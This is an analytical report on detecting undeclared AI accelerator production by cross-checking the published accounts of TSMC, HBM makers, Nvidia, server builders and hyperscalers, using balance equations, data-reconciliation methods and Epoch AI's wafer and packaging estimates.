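# Reconciling the public accounts of AI chip buyers and suppliers to detect undeclared production

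## Who buys from whom, what they publish, and what a declaration would add

AI accelerators are chips built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their supply chain is short. Vendors design the accelerators and sell them, foundries manufacture the chips from the vendors' designs, memory makers supply the memory, server builders assemble the servers, and cloud companies run the servers in data centers. Most of these companies are publicly traded and must publish accounts. Since one company's sale is another's purchase, an outsider can check whether the two figures match.

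Governments might use such comparisons to police an international agreement on AI that required each state to declare the accelerators its companies make. A state or company that meant to break the agreement would have a reason to leave some out. Undeclared production means accelerators or their components that a declaration should list but omits. Companies prepare their accounts mainly for investors and tax authorities, so the accounts might reveal the omission. But honest accounts also disagree, for example because a shipment spans the end of a quarter or because outsiders don't know the price. The method works only if the omission is larger than these ordinary disagreements.

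### From wafer to data center

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, first shipped in late 2024. Nvidia designed it and pays TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI accelerators, to produce the silicon. TSMC forms the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into dies. Each B200 contains two large processor dies. According to the data set *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for wafers this advanced.

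The dies need very fast memory beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Three companies make it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia seems to contract directly for at least some of its HBM, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the $160 billion in commitments, from the summer of 2026, to Nvidia itself. TSMC then joins the dies and HBM into one accelerator using a packaging process called CoWoS. When the vendor buys the memory, TSMC can package the HBM without recording its value as revenue.

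Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. The estimate comes from a bill of materials, a list of the chip's components with their quantities and costs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

Most Blackwell accelerators then go into racks of 72, together with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Nvidia builds only some of its customers' servers. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro, contract manufacturers working for cloud companies, and some cloud companies themselves build the rest. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete Nvidia-built servers of the previous generation brought in a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. When another firm builds the rack, Nvidia receives no money for the parts made by other companies.

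The last buyer in the chain is very often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta. SemiAnalysis, an analysis firm whose figures Epoch AI uses, put the price of a Blackwell rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. The hyperscaler records the rack as capital spending (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. By then, several companies have correctly recorded the same B200 in their books at values between roughly $6,400 and nearly $50,000.

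Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom, so the customer to look for in TSMC's accounts is Broadcom, not Google. Google's manufacturing partners, rather than Google itself, hold the stocks of finished TPUs. The same is true of Amazon and its Trainium accelerator.

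### What each company publishes

The accounts along this chain differ in frequency and detail. In the table below, a "process node" is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry names in nanometers.

| Company | What it publishes | How often | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Total revenue | Monthly | Taiwan dollars |
| TSMC | Wafer revenue by process node | Quarterly | Percent of wafer revenue |
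| TSMC | Wafers shipped, all nodes together | Quarterly | 12-inch-equivalent wafers |
| SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Company accounts, with remarks to investors on HBM | Quarterly | Won or US dollars; for HBM often a growth rate or a share |
| Nvidia | Revenue by line of business, inventory by stage of completion, supply commitments | Quarterly | US dollars |
| Contract server makers listed in Taiwan, such as Foxconn and Quanta | Total revenue | Monthly | Taiwan dollars |
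| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Capital spending | Quarterly | US dollars |

TSMC publishes its monthly revenue quickly, but only as a single sum for all customers and products, such as NT$514.81 billion for August 2026 (TSMC, 2026). Its quarterly split of wafer revenue by node is more useful because accelerators are concentrated in a few nodes. In the second quarter of 2026, 5-nanometer chips made up 33 percent of wafer revenue and 3-nanometer chips 30 percent (TSMC, 2026). In the third quarter, the 5-nanometer share fell to 28 percent and the 3-nanometer share rose to 33 percent, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC counts its 4-nanometer variants in the 5-nanometer family, which therefore includes Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators. Apple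 and other makers of consumer chips also buy wafers at the advanced nodes, so no node's share measures accelerator revenue alone.

TSMC's wafer count is one of the few physical quantities in the table. Dolphin Research's *TSM* (2026) gives 4.174 million wafers for the first quarter of 2026, at an average of $8,601 each. That average is the quarter's total revenue of $35.9 billion divided by the number of wafers. It combines old nodes with new ones and phone chips with accelerators, so it doesn't show what any one customer paid.

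Nvidia publishes more. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data center products. Its quarterly filings break inventory into raw materials, work in process (partly finished goods, carried at cost) and finished goods. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of one filing put total inventory at $19.8 billion in October 2025, up from $10.1 billion that January. Nvidia also discloses purchase obligations, or supply commitments, which cover what it has promised to buy from suppliers but has not yet received. These had climbed to $390 billion by the November 2026 results, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

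The accounts of memory makers and hyperscalers are harder to interpret. A memory maker's accounts cover many products besides HBM, and outsiders learn about HBM mainly from what executives choose to tell investors. A hyperscaler's capital spending includes land and electrical transformers as well as servers.

Almost all of these disclosures are in money rather than numbers of chips, with a few exceptions. Amazon has disclosed volumes for one generation of Trainium. Cambricon, a Chinese vendor, gives units produced and sold in its annual report, but only for all product lines together. Huang disclosed in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the Blackwell figure corresponds to 3 million accelerators. Epoch AI notes that companies do not disclose exact sales for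 most chips. An outsider has to divide revenue by an assumed price, and the estimate depends on that price. A billion dollars of revenue implies about 33,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, or 25,000 at $40,000.

### What a declaration would contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported and gives the verifier two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules. The second is to check that no undeclared uses exist in known data centers, hidden data centers or scattered collections of accelerators. Production matters to the second task because the accelerators in a hidden data center were made in a factory, and a complete record of factory output would show how many are missing.

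Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover manufacture in more detail. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow. By their count, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Under their proposals, companies at key points in the chain would register their production sites with a central verifier. Firms would keep chain-of-custody records of every transfer and period of storage for components. Inspectors would visit fabrication plants to confirm the claimed capacity, audit inventories and look for unauthorized production or distribution, aided by cameras and staff interviews. Once an accelerator reached a customer, a registry would record its owner and location, and each resale would require an update.

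A declaration built from these parts would give each registered plant's capacity and its output of each type of accelerator or component. It would also give the sender, receiver, date and quantity of each transfer, and the stock remaining in each warehouse. Quantities would be counted in chips, ideally with an identifier for each one. Company accounts contain hardly any of this, but they are useful as a check because a finance department and its auditors produced them for purposes unrelated to the agreement. A cheat would have to make the declaration and the company's accounts agree with each other and with the accounts of suppliers and customers.

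Such a duty to declare was still only a proposal when these papers appeared. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally, leaving only public estimates that were often very uncertain. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues likewise discussed verification for agreements that states might one day make. Without declarations, a reconciliation today can only test companies' figures against each other.

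Both papers give financial evidence a small role. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs, and place open-source information, which includes published accounts, among the "less robust" supplements. Scher and Thiergart list financial intelligence among the methods that states could use within a year, because covert AI projects are expensive and might leave a money trail. Intelligence agencies, however, can look at bank transfers and invoices that no company publishes. Scher and Thiergart also assume that the opponent is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on defeating the verifiers.

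The quantities that matter are small compared with the published totals. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of accelerators running for several months. Ten thousand B200s at $35,000 each would cost $350 million, about 0.3 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in a single recent quarter. At Epoch AI's estimate of production cost, they would add $64 million to the combined accounts of the companies that helped make them.

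### Three kinds of undeclared production

Whether and where undeclared production shows up in the accounts depends on how it escapes the declaration. A hypothetical vendor declares one million accelerators for a year, each priced at $35,000 and costing $6,400 to produce, and 100,000 accelerators end up where no verifier expects them.

The vendor, which publishes accounts, may have made 1.1 million accelerators instead of the 1 million it declared. If it sold the extra ones openly, its revenue would be $38.5 billion, while the declared accelerators would bring in only $35 billion at $35,000 each. A verifier who does not know the price could not detect the difference, because 1 million accelerators at $38,500 each would bring in the same sum, and that price is within the range Huang gave for the B200. If the vendor stored the extra accelerators instead, its inventory would rise by just $640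 million, because unsold goods are recorded at cost. The suppliers may have better evidence, because they would have sold wafers, packaging and memory for 1.1 million accelerators. A foundry that secretly runs extra wafers presents the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain.

The vendor might instead have made one million chips, as it declared, and sold 100,000 of them to an undeclared buyer. The production figure would then be true and match the vendor's accounts, but the declared customers' purchases would add up to $31.5 billion against sales of $35 billion. The difference is a residual, the supply that can't be attributed to known buyers. (Epoch AI's component data contain similar residuals for wafers, packaging and memory.) Innocent buyers also contribute to a residual, for example small firms and universities that an agreement might exempt from declaring, so a verifier would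 need to know its normal size before drawing conclusions from it.

The hardest case is a producer that publishes nothing, such as a state factory or a private company without public accounts. Its output doesn't change the known vendor's books or declaration. If it buys memory or wafers from companies that do publish accounts, their sales will exceed what the known vendors need, in this example by no more than the $640 million that the accelerators cost to make. Some Chinese production is already close to being this hard to trace. For Huawei's accelerators, Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts' volume estimates. If the hidden producer also makes its own wafers and memory, nobody's published accounts will reflect its output. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a whole chip supply chain in secret. They propose tracking the machines it would need, especially those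 for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print the finest circuits. They think this could probably prevent covert production for years, unless other ways of making the chips become viable. They worry about that most if highly capable AI systems are available to help.

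## The equations that should balance between buyers and sellers

A verifier looking for undeclared production first needs to know which figures would agree if nobody were hiding anything. One equation applies within a company, where the goods it had or made must equal the goods it shipped, scrapped or kept. Another applies when two companies trade, because the seller's record of the trade should match the buyer's.

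### The stock equation

For one company, one product and one period, the stock equation is:

*S*₀ + *P* = *D* + *W* + *S*₁

Here *S*₀ is the opening stock, *P* is production during the period, *D* is shipments to customers, *W* is scrap and *S*₁ is the closing stock. A vendor that starts a quarter with 200 accelerators, makes 1,000, ships 900 and scraps 50 should have 250 left. If its warehouse holds only 150, either 100 accelerators left without a record or one of the other numbers is wrong. The equation also covers components a company buys, with *P* as the quantity it receives and *D* as the quantity it builds into products.

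Accountants use the same equation in money. Opening inventory plus the cost of additions equals the cost of goods sold or written off plus closing inventory. Nvidia doesn't yet publish its purchases, but outsiders can use this equation to estimate them. For the three months to April 26, 2026, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports a cost of revenue of $20.5 billion and a rise in inventory from $21.4 billion to $25.8 billion. Nvidia must therefore have added about $24.9 billion in costs. That is only roughly what it paid suppliers, since cost of revenue also includes costs such as employees' stock compensation.

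A new US accounting rule will make this estimate less necessary. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains that public companies must disclose their purchases of inventory for fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026. Nvidia plans to start with its annual report for fiscal 2028. The rule requires purchases only as a single category, so Nvidia won't have to show how much it bought from TSMC and how much from SK hynix.

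### The counterparty equation

The counterparty equation compares the two sides of a sale:

*R* = *B* + *T* + *V*

*R* is the seller's revenue from one buyer during the period, and *B* is what that buyer recorded as purchases from the seller. *T* is the timing adjustment, which covers goods that the seller has recorded as sold but the buyer has not yet recorded as bought, minus any such goods left over from the previous period. *V* is the price adjustment, which covers anything that makes the two companies value the same goods differently, such as freight, import duties or exchange rates.

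Suppose a foundry records $100 million in sales to a vendor. Of those goods, $5 million worth are still in transit when the quarter ends, and the vendor adds $2 million of freight to the cost of the goods that have arrived, so it records purchases of $97 million. *T* is $5 million, *V* is minus $2 million, and the equation balances even though the two companies' figures differ by $3 million.

The supply chain has four main links, each with its own version of the equation. The table leaves out *T* and *V* to keep the equations short. A logic wafer is a wafer that carries processor dies.

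| Link | Equation | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry to vendor | *wL* + *cK* = *B*₁ | *w*: price of a logic wafer; *L*: logic wafers sold; *c*: price of a CoWoS wafer; *K*: CoWoS wafers sold; *B*₁: vendor's purchases from the foundry |
| Memory maker to vendor | *gH* = *B*₂ | *g*: price of a gigabyte of HBM; *H*: gigabytes sold; *B*₂: vendor's purchases of HBM |
| Vendor to server maker | *pN* = *B*₃ | *p*: price of an accelerator; *N*: accelerators sold; *B*₃: server maker's purchases of accelerators |
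| Server maker to cloud company | *rQ* = *B*₄ | *r*: price of a rack; *Q*: racks sold; *B*₄: the part of the cloud company's capital spending that pays for these racks |

In practice, vendors sell through more channels than this. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists distributors, cloud companies and AI model makers among its direct customers, as well as server makers. A verifier would need an equation for each buyer, and the revenues in those equations would have to add up to the vendor's total.

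### Turning money into accelerators

A declaration would give a number of chips, so a verifier has to convert the money in each equation into accelerators. This also lets the verifier compare companies at different points in the supply chain, because a foundry's revenue and a cloud company's capital spending should correspond to the same number of accelerators even if the dollar amounts differ.

The verifier estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price, and the number in inventory by dividing the inventory's value by unit cost, because companies carry inventory at cost. Dividing the value of a stock of finished B200s by a selling price of $35,000, rather than by their cost of about $6,400, would miss more than four-fifths of them. Partly finished goods need an even lower divisor, because the company has incurred only part of the cost of a chip whose die is still waiting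 for its memory.

One case supports estimating the number of chips by dividing inventory value by unit cost. In April 2025, American export restrictions left Nvidia with H20 accelerators it could not sell, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 accelerators, which matches the range in independent reports.

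Components require a recipe. Besides its two processor dies, each B200 needs 192 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI. The vendor has to buy more than that, because some dies fail their tests and some packages fail after assembly. A failed package takes its dies and memory with it. Epoch AI allows for these losses with three formulas, which look like this in the symbols used here:

- Logic wafers: *L* = *nN* ÷ (*d* × *y* × *z*)
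- CoWoS wafers: *K* = *N* ÷ (*k* × *z*)
- HBM in gigabytes: *H* = *hN* ÷ *z*

*N* is now the number of working accelerators produced. Each contains *n* dies and *h* gigabytes of memory. A logic wafer holds *d* dies, and a share *y* of them pass their tests. A CoWoS wafer holds *k* packages, and a share *z* of them work.

For example, if 60 percent of the 60 dies on a wafer pass, the 36 good dies are enough for 18 accelerators with two dies each. If 90 percent of the packages work, the wafer yields 16.2 accelerators on average, and 1,000 accelerators need about 62 wafers. But a verifier who believed that 70 percent of the dies passed would calculate nearly 1,170 accelerators from the same wafers. Epoch AI's range for the B200's die yield is 40 to 70 percent. An outsider who doesn't know the yield could easily miss an extra 100 accelerators, or suspect a company that made no extra ones.

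### Three counts of the same accelerators

Working backwards through the three formulas gives three counts of the same accelerators, one from logic wafers, one from packaging and one from memory. Engineers call this redundancy. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* defines a measurement as redundant if it could be calculated from the other measurements. For example, if TSMC published nothing about packaging, a verifier could still estimate the number of packages from the HBM sold.

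False accounts are harder to sustain when the figures can be checked against each other. To hide 100 B200s, the companies involved would have to leave 200 good dies, 100 packages and 19,200 gigabytes of memory out of their accounts, plus the right amount of scrap for each. If a company falsified only one of these figures, it would no longer match the other two.

The three counts are not fully independent. TSMC sells both the wafers and the packaging, so it could falsify two of them. All three also depend on *z*, the share of packages that work. If the true share is 90 percent and a verifier assumes 81 percent, every count comes out a tenth too low and the three still agree. A vendor could exploit this by reporting 100 good accelerators as failed packages. Its stock equation would still balance because it would list the missing accelerators as scrap, so only someone who inspected the scrap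 would find out.

### Combining counts that disagree

Even when buyers and sellers report honestly, their counts never match exactly, so a verifier needs a way to combine them. Chemical engineers have the same problem with meter readings in a plant. Whatever flows into a junction of pipes must flow out, but the readings for inflow and outflow never match exactly. Engineers solve this with data reconciliation, which Greg Stanley and Associates trace to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson. The method adjusts the readings as little as possible to make them balance, and changes unreliable readings more than reliable ones.

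Adjusting the readings "as little as possible" means using weighted least squares. The method finds the adjusted values that satisfy the balance and minimize the sum of (*m* − *x*)² ÷ *σ*² over all readings, where *m* is a reading, *x* is its adjusted value and *σ* is its typical error (the standard deviation).

Manenti's *Data Reconciliation* gives an example with three meters. One measures 101 tonnes an hour entering a unit, while the other two measure 48 and 54 tonnes leaving it, or 102 in total. If the meters are equally reliable, the method adjusts each reading by a third of the discrepancy to make the flows balance. The inflow becomes 101.33 and the outflows 47.67 and 53.67. If the inflow meter's typical error is twice that of the others, its reading changes by two-thirds of the discrepancy, because the method weights each adjustment by the square of the meter's typical error. The inflow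 then becomes 101.67 and the outflows 47.83 and 53.83.

For a larger network, Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, give the solution in one line:

*x̂* = *m* − *ΣA*ᵀ(*AΣA*ᵀ)⁻¹*Am*

Here *m* is the list of readings and *x̂* is the list of adjusted values. The matrix *A* contains the balance equations, one per row, and *Σ* describes the size of each reading's error and how much the errors vary together. In Manenti's example, *A* is the single row (1, −1, −1), and *Am* is the imbalance of −1 tonne. Engineers include stocks by treating a change in a tank's level as another flow.

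Narasimhan and Bhatt tested the formula on a simulated plant with six flows and four balances. Over 1,000 samples, reconciliation reduced the typical error of every flow by 28 to 61 percent. When they kept only three of the six meters, two could still be checked against each other and became more accurate. The third did not improve, because no remaining reading could be used to check it. Likewise, reconciliation cannot improve a company's figures if its trading partners publish nothing.

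The method combines three counts of accelerators into one. Suppose the logic wafers imply 1,050 accelerators with a typical error of 40, the packaging implies 990 with an error of 20, and the HBM implies 1,020, also with an error of 20. The best estimate is 1,010, with an error of about 13. That would be precise enough to expose 100 hidden accelerators if the three errors were unrelated, but the packaging yield affects all three. If a verifier knows that yield only to within 10 percent, the combined count has an error of about 100 accelerators, however closely the three counts agree.

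Least squares also assumes that every discrepancy is random noise and not a lie. It spreads each discrepancy across all the figures, so a single large error distorts the good ones. Engineers call these gross errors. They include broken meters and undetected leaks, and Greg Stanley and Associates warn that they can make the adjusted values worse than the raw ones. Suppose three suppliers' figures each imply 1,100 accelerators and a false declaration lists 1,000. With equal weights, the method gives 1,075, which lowers three true figures to fit the false one. A verifier should therefore leave the declaration out, estimate production from the other figures, and then use a statistical test to check whether the gap between the estimate and the declaration is too large to be an honest error.

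Finding the false figure is harder than noticing the mismatch. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) gives an example in which two streams enter a unit and two leave it. With only the total flow to balance, the paper's test gives all four meters the same score, so it cannot identify the faulty one. Balancing three chemical components separately singles out two of the meters. Balancing dies, packages and HBM separately could similarly narrow the search when checking a chip vendor. However, the errors in the example's two suspect meters nearly cancel each other, and tests of each balance on its own find nothing wrong.

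### A chain with 100 hidden accelerators

An invented supply chain has one foundry, one memory maker, one vendor, one server maker and one cloud company. The vendor makes 1,100 accelerators to the B200's recipe. It declares 1,000 and sells them to the server maker, which sells them on to the cloud company. The other 100 go straight from the factory to a hidden data center. The example assumes that nothing fails, stocks start and end at zero, and all prices are known.

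The table gives the number of accelerators that each company's accounts imply, depending on who leaves out the hidden ones.

| Who omits the 100 | Foundry's dies | Foundry's packaging | Memory maker's HBM | Vendor's accounts | Equations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | Foundry to vendor; memory maker to vendor |
| Vendor and foundry | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | Memory maker to vendor |
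| Vendor, foundry and memory maker | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

If only the vendor cheats, both of its suppliers' accounts contradict its own. The foundry reports selling 200 more dies and 100 more packages than the vendor recorded buying, and the memory maker reports selling 19,200 more gigabytes. The vendor could remove these mismatches by recording its purchases truthfully, but then its own stock equation would fail. Its accounts would show 2,200 dies received and 2,000 used, with none scrapped or in the warehouse.

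If the foundry also conceals production, the HBM count is the only remaining evidence. In this example, the foundry's two counts are both 1,000, while the HBM count is 1,100, which is correct. Least squares with equal weights gives an estimate of 1,033 and makes its largest correction to the HBM count. A verifier who trusted the majority would suspect the memory maker, even though the two matching counts come from the same foundry. The memory maker might also have sold the extra HBM to someone else, so the verifier would need to check its other customers.

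The evidence is also small in dollar terms. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of the HBM in one B200 at $2,900. For 100 hidden accelerators, the memory maker's unexplained sales would come to $290,000, while the accelerators would be worth $3.5 million at $35,000 each.

The two links further down the chain balance in all three cases because the hidden accelerators never pass through them. These links would help detect the extra accelerators only if the vendor sold them through the server maker and the buyers recorded them honestly. The server maker's purchases would then imply 1,100 accelerators, compared with the vendor's 1,000.

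When all the suppliers omit the hidden accelerators, every link balances at 1,000. Each supplier has to falsify its production as well as its sales, or its own stock equation will fail. For example, a memory maker that omitted 19,200 gigabytes from its sales but not its production should still have that memory in its warehouse. If the suppliers falsify both, a verifier would have to check whether the companies that sold them blank silicon wafers and chemicals supplied enough for 1,100 accelerators.

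## Comparing foundry revenue with accelerator output

Real foundries have many customers and keep their prices secret, so the equation linking foundry and vendor is much harder to fill in than in the invented chain. The fullest public attempt is a model that Epoch AI published in 2026 with its data on chip components. Epoch AI built it to find out how much of the world's advanced chipmaking goes into AI, but a verifier looking for undeclared production would have to make the same comparison.

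### The model's two sides

The model estimates the supply of advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM in each quarter. To estimate consumption, it takes the number of accelerators sold, adjusts for inventory and for the time between making a component and selling the finished chip, and multiplies by the amount of each component that each type of chip uses. The model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei, Cambricon or several smaller designers.

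Subtracting consumption from supply leaves a residual, which Epoch AI's tables label "Other". This residual would include any undeclared accelerators, but it also includes phone processors, the chips of untracked designers, idle capacity, stocks held by partners and the model's errors.

Epoch AI measures its uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each uncertain input, such as the price of a wafer, gets a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The simulation draws a value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. The published range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the results. The simulation can't correct for a bad input. If the true wafer price lies outside the range analysts consider plausible, none of the draws will include it.

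Estimates on the consumption side have had one good test. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's revenue that the company had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, while Jensen Huang's statement implies 3 million outside China. The estimate was therefore 460,000 too low, even though nobody was hiding accelerators. For the older Hopper generation, the estimate is 4.3 million and Huang's figure is 4 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high.

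### From revenue to wafers

TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts the 5-nanometer family at 35 percent of wafer revenue. Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also sells packaging and other services. Epoch AI puts 5-nanometer revenue at $10.08 billion, which implies that wafers brought in about 85 percent of total revenue. An outsider who applied the 35 percent to total revenue would get $11.8 billion and overestimate the number of wafers by 17 percent.

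Dividing $10.08 billion by an assumed $17,500 per wafer gives 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI does the same for every quarter and for the 3-nanometer family, using these prices:

| Node | Low price | Median price | High price | TSMC's revenue, 2025 | Wafers at the median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $25.6 billion | 1.28 million |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | $17,500 | $19,000 | $38.0 billion | 2.17 million |

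Epoch AI then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity at these nodes, which it assumes is 90 percent (range 85 to 95 percent). That gives about 3.8 million wafers worldwide.

The prices are the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI's median price for the 4-nanometer wafers in the 5-nanometer family is $18,500. If the whole family sold at that price, TSMC would have shipped 2.05 million wafers instead of 2.17 million. For 3-nanometer wafers, Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000 to count them and about $19,000 to estimate what the four designers spent.

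Epoch AI checked its 3-nanometer wafer counts against estimates from SemiAnalysis, which were 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 for the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's medians were 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent higher, or 93,000 wafers higher over the year. Epoch AI thinks the cause may be its use of a fixed price, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and 3-nanometer variants. If SemiAnalysis is right, TSMC's revenue implies an average price per wafer of about $22,700 in the first quarter and $22,100 in the third, both above the top of Epoch AI's price range.

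This agreement is reasonable for a study of market shares, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel when the quarters are added up. The check also leaves out the 5-nanometer family, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell.

Outsiders can't work out wafer prices from TSMC's total shipments either. TSMC shipped 15.02 million wafers in 2025, of which about 23 percent were 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, going by Epoch AI's estimate. In the last quarter, shipments fell 3 percent while dollar revenue rose 1.9 percent, so average revenue per wafer rose about 5 percent. Part of that increase came from a shift toward 3-nanometer wafers, whose share of wafer revenue rose from 23 to 28 percent. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* also infers rising chip prices from the figures. An outsider can't tell how much of the 5 percent came from the shift and how much from higher prices.

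### How many accelerators a price error can hide

To turn wafers into accelerators, a verifier can rearrange the earlier formula for logic wafers:

*N* = (*F* ÷ *w*) × (*d* × *y* × *z* ÷ *n*)

*F* is the foundry's revenue from wafers for one type of accelerator, and *w* is the price per wafer. The second bracket is the number of working accelerators per wafer, calculated from the dies per wafer (*d*), the die yield (*y*), the packaging yield (*z*) and the dies per accelerator (*n*).

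Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 gives a value for the second bracket. It puts the two processor dies at $900, so a $17,500 wafer must yield good dies for about 19 accelerators. Epoch AI then adds about $1,000 for packaging failures to the $4,900 cost of the dies, memory and packaging, which implies that roughly 83 percent of packages work. That leaves about 16 working accelerators per wafer. The range for packaging losses is $420 to $1,700, so the true number could be from 14 to 18 even if the die yield is right.

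If the assumed price of a 5-nanometer wafer is wrong by 5 percent, the count of 2.17 million wafers would be off by about 108,000. Those wafers would hold enough good dies for 2.1 million B200s, or about 1.7 million after packaging failures, which is more than half of the Blackwell accelerators Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Across Epoch AI's full price range, from $16,000 to $19,000 per wafer, the count varies by about 375,000 wafers, enough for 6 million B200s.

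A hidden program would be far smaller. The 100,000 undeclared accelerators in the earlier example would need about 6,200 wafers, or 0.3 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometer output in 2025. A verifier would have to know the average wafer price to within about $50 to detect them from annual revenue.

Even an exact wafer price wouldn't reveal the exact number of wafers sold, because TSMC rounds each node's share of wafer revenue to a whole percent. A published share of 35 percent could be anything from 34.5 to 35.5 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, half a percentage point of wafer revenue was about $144 million, which would pay for roughly 8,200 wafers, enough for 130,000 B200s.

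If the errors in the formula's inputs are independent, the percentage error in *N* is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared percentage errors. With errors of 5 percent in the price, 10 percent in the die yield and 5 percent in the packaging yield, the error in the number of accelerators is about 12 percent, or 120,000 in a million. This would be acceptable if *F* contained only accelerator revenue, but TSMC publishes revenue for a whole node, and accelerators are a small part of that revenue.

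According to Epoch AI, the four accelerator designers used about 10 percent of leading-edge logic capacity in 2025, up from 7.1 percent in 2024. They spent $7.0 billion on it, which would buy 400,000 wafers at $17,500 each. Most of the rest went into phones and computers, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four together. This residual is about nine times as large as the accelerator designers' share, and unexpectedly strong phone sales in one season could change it by more than any plausible hidden program would.

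Even the 10 percent is uncertain. In a separate analysis using similar steps, Epoch AI put the share at about 12 percent. 3DTested's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a forecast of 688,000 wafers worth $14.57 billion, nearly 300,000 wafers more than Epoch AI's wafer estimate. Some of the gap may come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, and the forecast may also have been wrong.

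TSMC's invoices would show the price and quantity for each customer, so a verifier with access to them would avoid most of these problems. With published figures alone, comparing foundry revenue with accelerator output can only reveal undeclared production large enough to noticeably change revenue for the whole process node.

### Packaging is a tighter check

Phone processors don't need CoWoS, so accelerators account for most of its use. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or 59 percent, which implies a total of roughly 640,000 wafers.

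The same 100,000 hidden B200s are easier to detect in packaging. Epoch AI prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that Blackwell uses, at $17,000 and the packaging of one B200 at $1,100. These prices imply that each wafer holds about 15 packages, of which 13 work. The hidden accelerators would need 7,700 CoWoS wafers, or 1.2 percent of the year's capacity, which is four times their share of 5-nanometer logic.

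TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates of how many wafers TSMC could package per month at the end of each year. These estimates range from 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and from 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. Epoch AI assumes capacity grew steadily between year-ends and adds up the monthly figures, although real capacity probably grew in jumps as new lines opened.

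Averaging the two year-end figures gives about 600,000 wafers for 2025 with the low estimates and 690,000 with the high ones. The four designers used about 560,000. That leaves a residual of roughly 40,000 to 130,000 wafers, enough for 500,000 to 1.7 million B200s. If Huang's figure is right, the 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's sales estimate would account for about 35,000 of those wafers.

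In October 2025, TSMC's managers said that advanced packaging was approaching 10 percent of total revenue, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. That would be a little under $3.3 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI's figures imply average CoWoS sales of about $2.4 billion a quarter in 2025, if other customers paid similar prices. The two figures are compatible because advanced packaging includes more than CoWoS. But TSMC's figure sets only a loose upper limit on CoWoS revenue, so it can't be used to distinguish between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers.

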